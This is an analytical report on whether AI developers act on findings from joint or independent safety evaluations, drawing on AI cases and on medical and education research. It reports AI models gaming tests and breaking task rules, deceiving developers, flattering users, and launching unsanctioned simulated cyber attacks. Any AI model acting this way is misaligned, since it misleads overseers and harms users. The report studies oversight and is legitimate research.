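CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but it found the important flaws after the launch. Its team found two weaknesses that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with another form of attack and succeeded about half the time. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

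The weakness Aurascape reported was less serious. It affected temporary machines, each tied to one user's session, and did not expose ChatGPT customers' data. Aurascape says in a press release that OpenAI repaired it, but a security company benefits from publicising its discoveries. The repair would not count as a documented response unless OpenAI has also credited the company publicly.

Both cases show that a developer will act on a finding from a test it did not help design. They also suggest that the kind of flaw affects the developer's response at least as much as whether the evaluation was joint or independent. A security hole in a product usually has an identifiable cause, and nobody at the company has a reason to defend it. Apollo's finding was about the model's general behaviour, which is harder to repair and easier to dispute. A fair comparison of joint and independent evaluations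 would need findings of the same kind from each.

### When the evaluator agrees with the company

METR's two partnership reports from 2026 led to no visible change, but they gave the developers little reason to make one.

METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but the model exploited flaws in the test or broke its rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. The figures below are for tasks the model completes half the time.

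| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Although METR designed the evaluation, it based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

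METR found some reassurance in the cheating because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, which OpenAI then shared with METR. METR thought this made it more likely that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A future model that misbehaved much less might be more worrying if it had merely learned to avoid detection.

METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review. But because OpenAI could have blocked some of them, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, which means it was not claiming to control the release.

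METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and used five difficult tasks, one of them based on a competition to train a small language model quickly. It examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not aim to check any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. It drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text.

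Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators who tested the model before release. METR's summary appeared in the system card on launch day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that outside testing was consistent with the company's conclusion that its measures showed no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic gave the model the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. It also temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks, but attributed this to the model's capabilities, not to METR's work.

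An independent evaluation can be useful even when the developer changes nothing, because it may confirm that the plan was reasonable. Counting these two cases as failures would penalise METR for agreeing with the companies. The Opus 4 case is a better test of influence because Apollo's advice conflicted with a release.

### Which tests can block a launch

OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows that even a warning from the company's own staff may not change a release decision. The update, which OpenAI prepared in April 2025, turned out to make the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

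OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before release, the company's automated tests of the update generally looked good and the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers on the staff felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and released the update.

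OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later admitted that releasing the update was a mistake.

The testers had many of the advantages that supporters expect from joint design. They knew the model and how OpenAI wanted it to behave, they worked with it before launch, and the people making the decision heard from them. But no rule made their concern a reason to stop the launch. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception more to track progress. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly.

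GPT-6 Astra is a useful contrast because OpenAI already had a written threshold for "Critical" hacking ability. Before the release, OpenAI reported that its preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. It therefore expanded its tests of safeguards and security controls, and in September it rated the model "Critical".

Outside results pointed in the same direction. Irregular found that Astra's average success rate on one set of complete simulated attacks was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear whether this contributed to the rating. On 28 September, when the model was already public, the UK's AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI's December result supports the "Critical" rating but came too late to have caused it, although such a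 result could make it harder for OpenAI to lower the rating later.

The contrast between the two cases suggests that a well-designed joint test may have little effect if nobody has decided beforehand what must happen after a bad result. But two cases can't prove that written thresholds explain the different outcomes, and OpenAI also had much clearer evidence about Astra's hacking than about GPT-4o's personality.

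### Similar scores, different releases

The UK AISI tested both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and found similar results, so the two can also be compared. It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The model completed the attack three times and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

GPT-5.5 later completed the attack too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute found the two models similar in hacking ability, though the simulated network had no active defenders. Yet Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 widely available.

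The institute's scores can't explain this difference. The companies may have had different confidence in their safeguards, different internal results or different commercial reasons to launch. Similar scores on hacking tests also don't mean the models were equally risky overall. Still, after similar findings, one company may release a model widely while another is much more cautious. Anyone comparing joint evaluations at one company with independent evaluations at another could easily mistake a difference between the companies for a difference between the methods.

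### Changing a safeguard or holding back a model

The strongest case for joint evaluation concerns safeguards. Engineers can adjust a safeguard such as a filter in days, sometimes without affecting most customers. Delaying a model may cost the company revenue and let a competitor launch first, and it usually needs a decision from senior executives. A company's willingness to repair a filter is therefore poor evidence that it would hold back a model.

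Joint and independent tests can rank differently depending on whether researchers count delays or safeguard changes. Suppose testers find a serious flaw three weeks before a launch. If they work closely with the engineers, the company may fix it in two weeks and launch on time, but if they work alone and report it on the last day, the company may have to postpone. The independent test would appear more influential to a researcher who counted only delays, and the joint test would to one who counted only safeguard changes made before the planned launch date. Yet the joint test might have left the public just as safe as the independent one.

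For some dangers, though, a better safeguard can't replace a decision about release. Examples include published weights and a model that deceives its own developers, since a filter that blocks users' dangerous requests doesn't stop the model's deception. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 concerned this kind of deception and covered use both within Anthropic and by the public.

Joint evaluators may also find it harder to recommend a delay, because after months of helping to repair a safeguard, they have a personal stake in believing that it works. The cases contain no direct evidence of this. But the UK institute's work with OpenAI on biological safeguards was meant to improve them continuously and was not tied to a particular launch, so its success is weak evidence of what would happen if the institute recommended against releasing a model.

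### Why the cases cannot settle cause

In these cases, the joint and independent work differed in several ways besides who designed the tests. The UK institute had about three months, deep access and regular meetings with engineers. METR had two weeks with Claude Opus 5.5. With three months, METR might have found more flaws that Anthropic could fix, even if it had designed every test alone.

Independent evaluations also vary from one developer to another. The Future of Life Institute compared outside testing at eight developers, using a 2025 model from each. It recorded no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The table shows the longest pre-release access and the deepest technical access that four of the other developers reported giving any outside evaluator.

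| Developer and model | Longest access | Deepest access | Did testing finish before wide use inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Between 2 and 3 weeks | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Between 3 and 5 weeks | Ordinary model, without filters | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Yes |
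| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Helpful-only or base model | Yes, for deception, hacking and awareness of tests |

A base model has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant. These entries rely heavily on the companies' own answers, and xAI did not name its evaluators. Even so, they show why the label "independent" is too broad for a causal comparison. OpenAI's outside testers could still have influenced GPT-5's public release, but OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely.

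Joint and independent evaluations are also hard to compare because a company is more likely to set up a joint project on a risk it already plans to reduce. OpenAI wanted stronger biological safeguards, so it gave the UK institute the means to attack them and had engineers ready to make repairs. That desire may have led OpenAI both to collaborate and to fix the flaws. The institute's reports surely helped the engineers find particular weaknesses, but joint work on an unwelcome question might not lead to as many changes.

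Companies also control much of the evidence about what happened after an evaluation. OpenAI has the final say on what goes into its system cards, and it wrote the fullest account of the fixes it made after the UK institute's tests. At Google DeepMind, outside evaluators chose their methods and handed over their analyses and raw data, then the company's experts rated the severity of the results and wrote internal reports. Companies have a reason to announce successful collaborations, but may never disclose failed ones. Independent evaluators have a similar bias, since they are more likely to publicise a flaw, whether or not the company fixed it, than tests that found nothing.

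Outsiders cannot see what the developer would have done without the evaluation. Even when a launch is delayed just after an evaluator reports a worrying result, the cause may be faulty software, a shortage of computing power or a government order.

### A study that could tell them apart

Researchers could learn much more from a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who designs each evaluation. The Gujarat experiment randomly assigned auditors to factories. Here, researchers would assign types of evaluation to checkpoints. The study could work as follows:

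1. Several developers agree to take part, and an outside body, such as a university, registers the plan and keeps the records.
2. When a checkpoint is ready for testing, the developer records what it intends to do: the launch date, safeguards, risk rating and who will get access. The outside body seals this record.
3. For each risk, such as biological misuse or deception, a random draw decides whether outside evaluators design the test alone or with the developer's engineers. Every team gets the same amount of time, budget and access, and the same broad question.
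4. All teams deliver their findings on the same day and in the same format to the people who make the release decision.
5. The developer records its final decision and its reasons. A panel that doesn't know which type of evaluation took place compares the decision with the sealed plan.
6. Other testers check whether any repairs work on the version that the developer releases.

The sealed plan matters most because it lets the panel exclude changes the developer had already scheduled and count every departure from the plan, including those the developer would never have announced.

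The main measure should be the share of evaluations that lead to a worthwhile change, not the share of findings that do, because joint teams may find more flaws, or different ones. If joint teams find 20 flaws and the company fixes 10, while independent teams find five and the company fixes four, the company has fixed a larger share of the independent teams' findings (80% against 50%), but the joint teams' work has led to more fixes.

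Researchers could test whether a company's safety staff trust joint or independent evaluations more by running a separate exercise with mock release decisions. They would give staff the same written result and vary only whether it was described as coming from a joint or an independent evaluation. However, people may be more willing to delay an imaginary launch than a real one.

A rough formula gives the number of evaluations needed in each group:

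*n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of independent and joint evaluations that lead to the change in question. The constant 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The percentages below are invented.

| What researchers count | Independent | Joint | Evaluations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
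| Changes to safeguards, large difference | 20% | 60% | 20 |
| Changes to safeguards, moderate difference | 20% | 40% | 79 |
| Delayed releases | 2% | 6% | 373 |

Researchers would need 158 evaluations in all to detect the moderate difference in safeguards. Testing six risks on each checkpoint would take about 27 checkpoints, which several developers might together produce in a year or two. Researchers would need somewhat more in practice, because evaluations of the same checkpoint influence one another.

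Delays are much harder to study because a developer delays a whole model, so researchers would have to use one type of evaluation for all the risks on each checkpoint. At the rates in the table, they would need nearly 750 checkpoints. A realistic experiment could show which type of evaluation changes more safeguards, but probably not which type delays more releases. To study delays, researchers would have to rely on detailed histories of individual decisions, which would require access to the sealed plans and internal discussions.

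The experiment would have other weaknesses. The developer's staff would know which tests they had helped design, and might use what they learned from one test to fix a flaw that an independent team was about to report. They might also act more responsibly because researchers were watching. To avoid exposing the public to extra risk, the developer would have to run the randomly assigned evaluations in addition to all its normal tests, which would make the effect of each assigned evaluation smaller and harder to detect.

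Developers may not want to hand over sealed release plans, since a leak could reveal a launch date to competitors. An easier first step would be for one company to let embedded evaluators read the records of its last 20 release decisions. The evaluators could look for findings that arrived before each decision, check whether the plan changed in the days after each one arrived, and ask the people involved why. This review would include the private warnings and unpublicized fixes missing from public cases, though it would not remove the differences in timing, access and subject.

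## What do studies of research done with practitioners show about influence and bias?

Researchers in health and education have long had to choose between working with the people who will use their findings and staying independent of them. Some have studied whether decision-makers make more use of research they helped design, and others how results differ when the company that sells a product funds the study or takes part in it. The evidence that collaboration increases influence is thin and mixed. There is much stronger evidence that studies with company involvement tend to produce results that suit the company, though most of it concerns funding, not joint design.

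### Do decision-makers use research they helped to design?

In a research-practice partnership, researchers work with practitioners, such as the leaders of a school district, over several projects. Both sides agree on the problem to study and share authority over the work. *Research-Practice Partnerships in Education* (Coburn, Penuel and Farrell, 2015) reviewed what was known about these partnerships in education and other fields.

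Programmes that came out of partnerships have mostly done well when researchers tested them. In a large randomised trial of the Communities That Care model, researchers helped groups of local agencies choose programmes to prevent problems among teenagers. Leaders in these communities were more likely than those in the control communities to put resources into prevention. Young people there also drank and smoked less and committed fewer delinquent acts.

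But the control communities had neither the partnership nor the programmes, so the trial can't show whether the programmes would have worked as well if researchers had developed them alone. Coburn and colleagues acknowledge the same gap across the field.

Only a few studies looked at the effect of the partnerships themselves. Several found that practitioners in partnerships had more access to research. One study found that they used it extensively in decisions, another found limited use, and two found that use varied within and between school districts. Most of these studies followed a single partnership, so they can't show which ways of working together lead to more use. Much of what is known about how partnerships operate comes from researchers' recollections of their own projects, and those recollections are open to hindsight bias.

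A review in health care found even less. In *Integrated knowledge translation (IKT) in health care*, Gagliardi, Berta and colleagues (2016) looked for studies of integrated knowledge translation, Canadian health researchers' term for ongoing collaboration between researchers and decision-makers. They screened 14,754 titles from 2005 to 2014, read 106 studies in full and found 13 that had evaluated such a collaboration. These 13 used case studies, interviews or a mixture of methods, and none was a randomised trial.

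Only four of the 13 studies assessed whether anyone had used the research to make a decision. Two reported that it influenced policy, one that it influenced services, and one that policymakers had not used it. The most common benefit, reported by seven studies, was that researchers and decision-makers became better able to work in partnership. That may lead to more influence later, but a partnership can produce this benefit without changing any decision.

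Gagliardi and colleagues could not find a type of collaboration that worked better than others. Of the seven partnerships with dedicated government funding, two had only positive results, four had mixed results and one had poor results. One study that involved decision-makers at every stage reported only benefits, but so did three that involved them at some stages. There were few studies, and they described poorly what the partners did, so Gagliardi and colleagues could easily have missed a real advantage of deeper involvement.

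The review also excluded collaborations between doctors and industry, so it has no direct evidence on partners with a product to sell. *Moving knowledge into action for more effective practice, programmes and policy* is a 2018 plan for a research programme to test whether involving users makes research more relevant and useful. It describes involving users as broadly accepted but notes that the research supporting it is limited.

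Personal contact has somewhat better support. Gagliardi and colleagues cite earlier research in which decision-makers repeatedly named in-person contact with researchers as the biggest influence on whether they used evidence. But researchers can have that contact without sharing control of the design. An evaluator who writes a test alone and then spends a week explaining the results to a company's safety staff might get much of the same benefit.

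### What collaboration costs

Oliver, Kothari and Mays (2019) argue in *The dark side of coproduction* that advocates of coproduction, their term for research that includes the people with a stake in it, rarely mention its costs. Supporters hope that coproduction will improve research, make people more likely to use it, share power more fairly and build trust. Oliver and colleagues found very few evaluations that tested for these benefits.

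They describe several kinds of cost:

- Meetings, travel and administration take time and money, often from people with other jobs to do.
- Disagreements can damage relationships and contribute to stress and burnout.
- Researchers may lose time for other work, and colleagues may come to see them as partisan.
- Partners may steer the research towards dull or repetitive questions, use it to justify past decisions, or keep unwelcome findings from publication.
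- Practitioners who share uncertainties or admit mistakes make themselves vulnerable, and may feel used if the researchers ignore their views.
- The public may come to regard researchers as just another lobby group.

Oliver and colleagues drew partly on their own experience and did not measure how often the problems they list occur. Their list describes what can go wrong, but it is not evidence that collaboration usually does more harm than good.

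In *Lost in the shadows*, Williams, Sarre and colleagues objected that Oliver and colleagues had defined coproduction too broadly. If the term covers everything from a brief consultation to equal control over a study, a drawback of one arrangement may not apply to another. "Partnership" is just as broad a term in AI evaluation.

### Company sponsorship of medical research

There is much more evidence on bias. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to have favourable results (a risk ratio of 1.27). If 60 of every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

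| What Cochrane compared | Papers | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | Not given in the summary |

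Poor technique does not seem to explain the difference. Cochrane found no difference in how well the two groups of studies assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or reported the outcomes they had planned to measure. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain.

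A company can influence a result without breaking any of the rules those checks cover. According to Medical Xpress (2017), the reviewers said sponsors might do this in several ways, such as through how they frame the question, design the study, analyse the data and word the conclusions. A sponsor can, for example, choose a convenient comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be honest and careful but still not show whether a competitor's drug is better.

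A sponsor can also influence which subjects researchers study. The same article describes an analysis of research projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% of the projects focused on physical inactivity as a health risk and 10% focused on highly processed food. The research as a whole can direct attention away from the sponsors' products even if no individual study is wrong.

It is less clear that sponsored studies are more likely to overstate their results. Cochrane found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. But *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* combined seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found that industry studies were no more likely to contain spin (risk ratio 1.08, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.34). Readers who check only for exaggerated wording may therefore miss bias introduced by the choice of research question.

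### When academics and companies run a trial together

Cochrane compared studies by sponsor, so its figures don't isolate the effect of joint design. *Randomised trials in context* describes a study of 546 registered drug trials by Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl. They came closer to isolating that effect by looking separately at trials that had both a non-profit sponsor and a contribution from industry.

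| Sponsor | Trials with a favourable outcome |
|---|---|
| Industry | 85% |
| Non-profit, with an industry contribution | 85% |
| Non-profit, without an industry contribution | 62% |
| Government | 50% |

The trials with mixed backing had favourable outcomes as often as those sponsored by companies, which suggests that a non-profit partner may not cancel out a company's influence. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the contributions, and companies may have preferred to support trials of drugs that already looked promising. A contribution could also mean supplying the drug for free as well as helping to design the trial.

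*Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined what academics and industry each did in the 200 most recent trials in leading medical journals that had full industry funding and at least one academic author.

| Stage of the trial | Funder took part | Academic authors took part |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 92% | 84% |
| Data analysis | 73% | 40% |
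| Reporting | 87% | 99% |

Academics helped report nearly every trial but helped analyze fewer than half. Only eight trials (4%) were carried out entirely by academics, without the funder or a research company it had hired taking part in any stage. A list of authors from both sides is therefore weak evidence of who controlled the result. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* adds that an apparently independent steering committee may not prevent a sponsor's influence, because the sponsor often owns the data and academics often have limited rights to publish.

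Rasmussen and colleagues also surveyed the lead academic authors, and 80 of the 200 answered. Twenty-nine of the 80 (36%, though the paper prints 33%) said academics had the final say on the design. Most respondents found the collaboration beneficial. Nine reported disagreements with the funder, mostly about design or reporting, and three said the funder had delayed publication. These numbers are low, but academics with bad experiences may have been less willing to answer, and 83% of all the lead authors had other ties to the funder.

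In *Shining a light on industry collaboration*, Rasmussen and Lundh (2018) advised academics to refuse to collaborate when a company demands control over a trial's design, conduct, data, analysis or reporting. Some joint AI research would do fairly well by this standard. In Apollo Research and OpenAI's study of reward-seeking, for instance, an Apollo researcher ran the main experiments. In the gpt-oss review, however, OpenAI controlled the method, data and conclusions, and outsiders could only advise.

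### The same product, tested by different people

If companies tend to pay for studies of better products, sponsored studies will have better results even when nobody has biased them. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) dealt with this problem by comparing studies of the same teaching programme, using data from the What Works Clearinghouse, an American collection of education research. After controlling for other differences between the studies and programmes, they found that studies conducted or funded by a programme's developer showed effects 1.7 times as large, on average, as independent studies of the same programme.

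For example, if independent researchers found that a reading course raised scores by 0.10 standard deviations, studies with the developer's involvement would typically find 0.17. A school might then choose that course over a better one that only independent researchers had tested. According to the abstract, reproduced in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), the larger effects were not simply due to developers evaluating more effective programmes.

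Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers were more likely to withhold disappointing results. A government or foundation that pays for a study usually expects a report whatever the result, while a developer can decide not to release one. If withheld results are the main cause of bias, giving an outside partner the right to publish may protect against it better than giving them a larger role in designing the study. Wolf and colleagues also recommend preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their plans before they see the results.

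EdCentral, which summarises education research, describes a review of 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes that found larger average effects on tests whose creators might have had a stake in the programme than on other tests. These creators included researchers as well as developers, so money is probably not the only cause. People who write both a course and its test may test what the course teaches best. A team that strengthens an AI safeguard and also writes the test for it could make the same mistake in good faith.

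### What AI practitioners respond to

Studies of AI practitioners are smaller and mostly concern fairness, but they bear more directly on why a company acts on a result. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* describes a fairness checklist that Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed with 48 practitioners over several rounds. According to the abstract, as reproduced by the Inclusive Design Research Centre, people may misuse a checklist that doesn't meet practitioners' needs. The researchers concluded that a good checklist could formalize improvised habits and strengthen the position of individual employees who raise concerns.

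This is a plausible way for joint design to increase influence. An engineer who wants to delay a product has a better chance of being heard if the company has already agreed to a procedure that calls for her objection. But the researchers studied what practitioners wanted from a checklist and what might make one effective. They did not compare products built with the checklist to products built without it, or to products built with a checklist written only by outsiders.

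Later work suggests that designing a tool with practitioners doesn't make it ready for every team. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how practitioners might adapt a fairness checklist to their own work, because general-purpose tools can lack the detail a particular team needs. A safety test designed with one team could have the same limitation when another team uses it.

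Practitioners also need support from their employers. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) found that they wanted their organisations to provide guidance and resources for disaggregated evaluations, which measure a system's performance separately for different groups of people. Without that support, fairness work may depend on employees who volunteer for it. Deng et al. (2023) found that practitioners went beyond their job descriptions to explain fairness concepts to colleagues in other roles and to agree with them on what an evaluation should achieve. An outside evaluator probably needs someone inside the company to do this work, regardless of who designed the test.

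*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct account of what motivates developers. It covers seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored each report from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result properly.

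Developers' reports scored an average of 0.77, and third-party evaluations 2.64. The gap is partly due to how the researchers found their material. They looked for outside studies on particular subjects, but included developers' reports even if they didn't address those subjects at all. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not whether the evaluation was sound, so an outside study could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

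Changes in reporting over time are better evidence of motives, because companies that once published information evidently knew how to produce it. Meta reported on bias in detail for some of its early models, but only vaguely for the most recent one in the study. Across developers, reporting on environmental costs fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023.

To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025, for 45 to 90 minutes each. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies run them for compliance and to reduce risk, so that they can make an informed decision. Interviewees also linked companies' attention to toxic content with fear of reputational damage. One said that companies played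 down bias because of the political climate, and another said that they avoided reporting on the environment so as not to look bad.

The published answers emphasize consequences for the company far more than who designed a test. But the interviews covered why developers run and report evaluations, not whether they act on an outsider's finding, and ten people can't represent the industry. Reuel and colleagues also left out the cooperative reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute because those covered other risks, so the study provides no evidence on the arrangements that matter most for a comparison with joint safety testing.

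*Audit Cards* also drew on interviews with ten expert stakeholders about how evaluators should report their work. It found that evaluation reports rarely explained how the auditors were chosen and gave few details of their access and resources (an average score of 0.35 out of 2, compared with 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested). A company's decision-maker might already know these facts, but an outside reader would rarely have enough information to allow for the kind of bias found in drug trials.

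### Does any of this apply to release decisions?

The main difference is that an AI developer is both a research partner and the party being judged. A health authority that helps test a depression programme can usually drop it if it fails, but a developer may have spent years building the model it helps test and could lose sales to a competitor if the result is bad. Health and school officials' willingness to use research is therefore a poor guide to how a developer will treat an unwelcome finding.

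Some education partnerships do analyse a district's own policies, so the contrast isn't absolute. Coburn and colleagues suggest that findings contrary to practitioners' beliefs could turn them against research, but little is known about how often this happens. Companies in digital mental health are a closer match. *Principles of Industry-Academic Partnerships Informed by Digital Mental Health Collaboration* reports that all 18 respondents who had run a randomised trial with an academic thought their organisation was adequately involved in its design. Their satisfaction doesn't show that any of them would have withdrawn a product after a bad result.

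Oliver and colleagues offer early advice on when to favour coproduction, based on judgement because evidence is scarce. When applied to AI safety evaluations, some of this advice supports coproduction with industry and some weighs against it.

| Circumstance | Oliver and colleagues' advice | Does it apply to an evaluation before release? |
|---|---|---|
| People are likely to contest the findings | Less coproduction | Often, especially for findings about deception |
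| The partner is responsible for the success of what is being judged | Less | Yes |
| The study asks how to carry something out, not whether to go ahead | More | Yes for improving a filter, no for deciding whether to release |
| The main goal is to use the findings in decisions | More | Yes |
| Researchers can't do the work without the partner's cooperation | More | Yes for most unreleased models |

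The third row may be the most useful. It suggests that developers and outsiders should repair safeguards together, while someone less involved judges whether the repaired model is safe enough to release. The UK AI Security Institute's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards fits the first role well, and Apollo's advice against deploying the early version of Claude Opus 4 fits the second. One organisation could do both jobs with separate teams, but it would still depend on the same developer for access.

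The evidence on sponsorship is also hard to apply to AI safety evaluations, because sponsors in the two fields may want different results. A drug company usually wants its trial to detect a benefit, so a crude measurement may work against it. An AI developer testing for a dangerous ability may prefer to find nothing, which a crude test makes more likely. The closest medical equivalent is a search for side effects. Cochrane's evidence on harms came from only four papers, and its confidence interval is wide enough to be consistent with a large bias in the sponsor's favour, no bias, or a bias against the sponsor.

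In drug research, the worry is that a company's help makes its product look better, whereas in capability testing, a developer's honest help in drawing out a model's abilities makes the model look more dangerous. Joint design could therefore reduce bias if the developer makes a real effort to draw out those abilities, and outsiders need enough access to check whether it has.

A simple calculation shows how much extra influence would be needed to make up for bias. Suppose a share *u* of evaluations report an unfavourable result, and the company acts on a share *a* of those results. The share of evaluations that lead to action is then

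*u × a.*

Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl found that 38% of non-profit trials without an industry contribution lacked a favourable outcome, compared with 15% of those with one. If AI evaluations had the same gap, and a company acted on 20% of unfavourable independent results, 7.6% of independent evaluations would lead to action. For joint evaluations to lead to action as often, the company would have to act on about 51% of their unfavourable results, roughly two and a half times the 20% for independent ones.

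These figures only illustrate the trade-off. Some of the gap between the drug trials may reflect real differences between the drugs, and joint AI evaluators may find more problems than independent ones because they have better access. The calculation also treats all actions as equally valuable and ignores the harm of false reassurance, since a biased test that finds nothing can persuade a company to release a model it would otherwise have examined further.

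Regulators also help decide how some drug trials are designed, but most AI evaluations have no regulator in that role. Ten of the 80 authors who answered Rasmussen and colleagues' survey said that a drug regulator had the main say over the comparison treatment, the outcomes or the final design. In those trials, the company and the academics working with it could not settle those questions between themselves. By contrast, OpenAI made the final decision when it and its reviewers disagreed about which biological test should count towards the gpt-oss risk threshold.

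## Who can require a company to act on a finding?

Among public authorities in Europe and the United States, only the European Commission has an explicit power to make a developer fix or withdraw a model because of its risks. US states can fine developers, mainly for breaking rules the developers wrote themselves. The US federal government has intervened in releases, but without a settled procedure. Neither Europe nor the United States requires a company to fix anything solely because of an evaluator's finding.

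| Who could insist | How | Does it exist today? | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, under its own framework | Executives apply the policy they wrote | Yes | Weak alone, because the developer interprets the policy and can rewrite it |
| The board or its safety committee | Directors overrule the executives | Yes | Potentially strong, but directors choose whether to act |
| A regulator | It fines the developer or orders a repair or withdrawal | Orders in the EU, fines in some American states | The strongest on paper, but new |
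| A court | It awards damages | Yes, under ordinary law | Slow, and usually available only after someone has suffered harm |
| A customer | It refuses to buy | Case by case | Depends on how much the customer spends |
| An insurer | It makes cover conditional on a repair | Barely | Weak for now |

### The developer's own promises

Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model with dangerous biological abilities until the model's filters withstand expert attack. If an outside team breaks the filters and the company releases the model anyway, the team's finding is evidence of a violation.

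But the company can choose a vague threshold, or change its policy before the launch and publish a justification. The law also gives it a reason to promise less, because a strict framework is easier to break than a loose one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five large developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these have "weak teeth" and sometimes leave unclear who has the authority to decide.

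A company's board can require executives to fix a problem when they would rather launch. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release over safety concerns, but the committee is not required to do so in response to any evaluator's finding.

### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent developer that hasn't signed. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the act and can expect more requests for information.

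Appendix 3.5 of the code, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires qualified independent outsiders to evaluate a model in addition to the company's own staff. A company can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip outside testing if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

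Under the code, a company may proceed after evaluating a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation. If they aren't, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Before the launch, it must give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining whether and how outside evaluators' input informed the decision. This is the closest current law comes to requiring a company to respond to a finding. The company can still reject the finding, but it has to account for it to the AI Office, which has legal power over the company.

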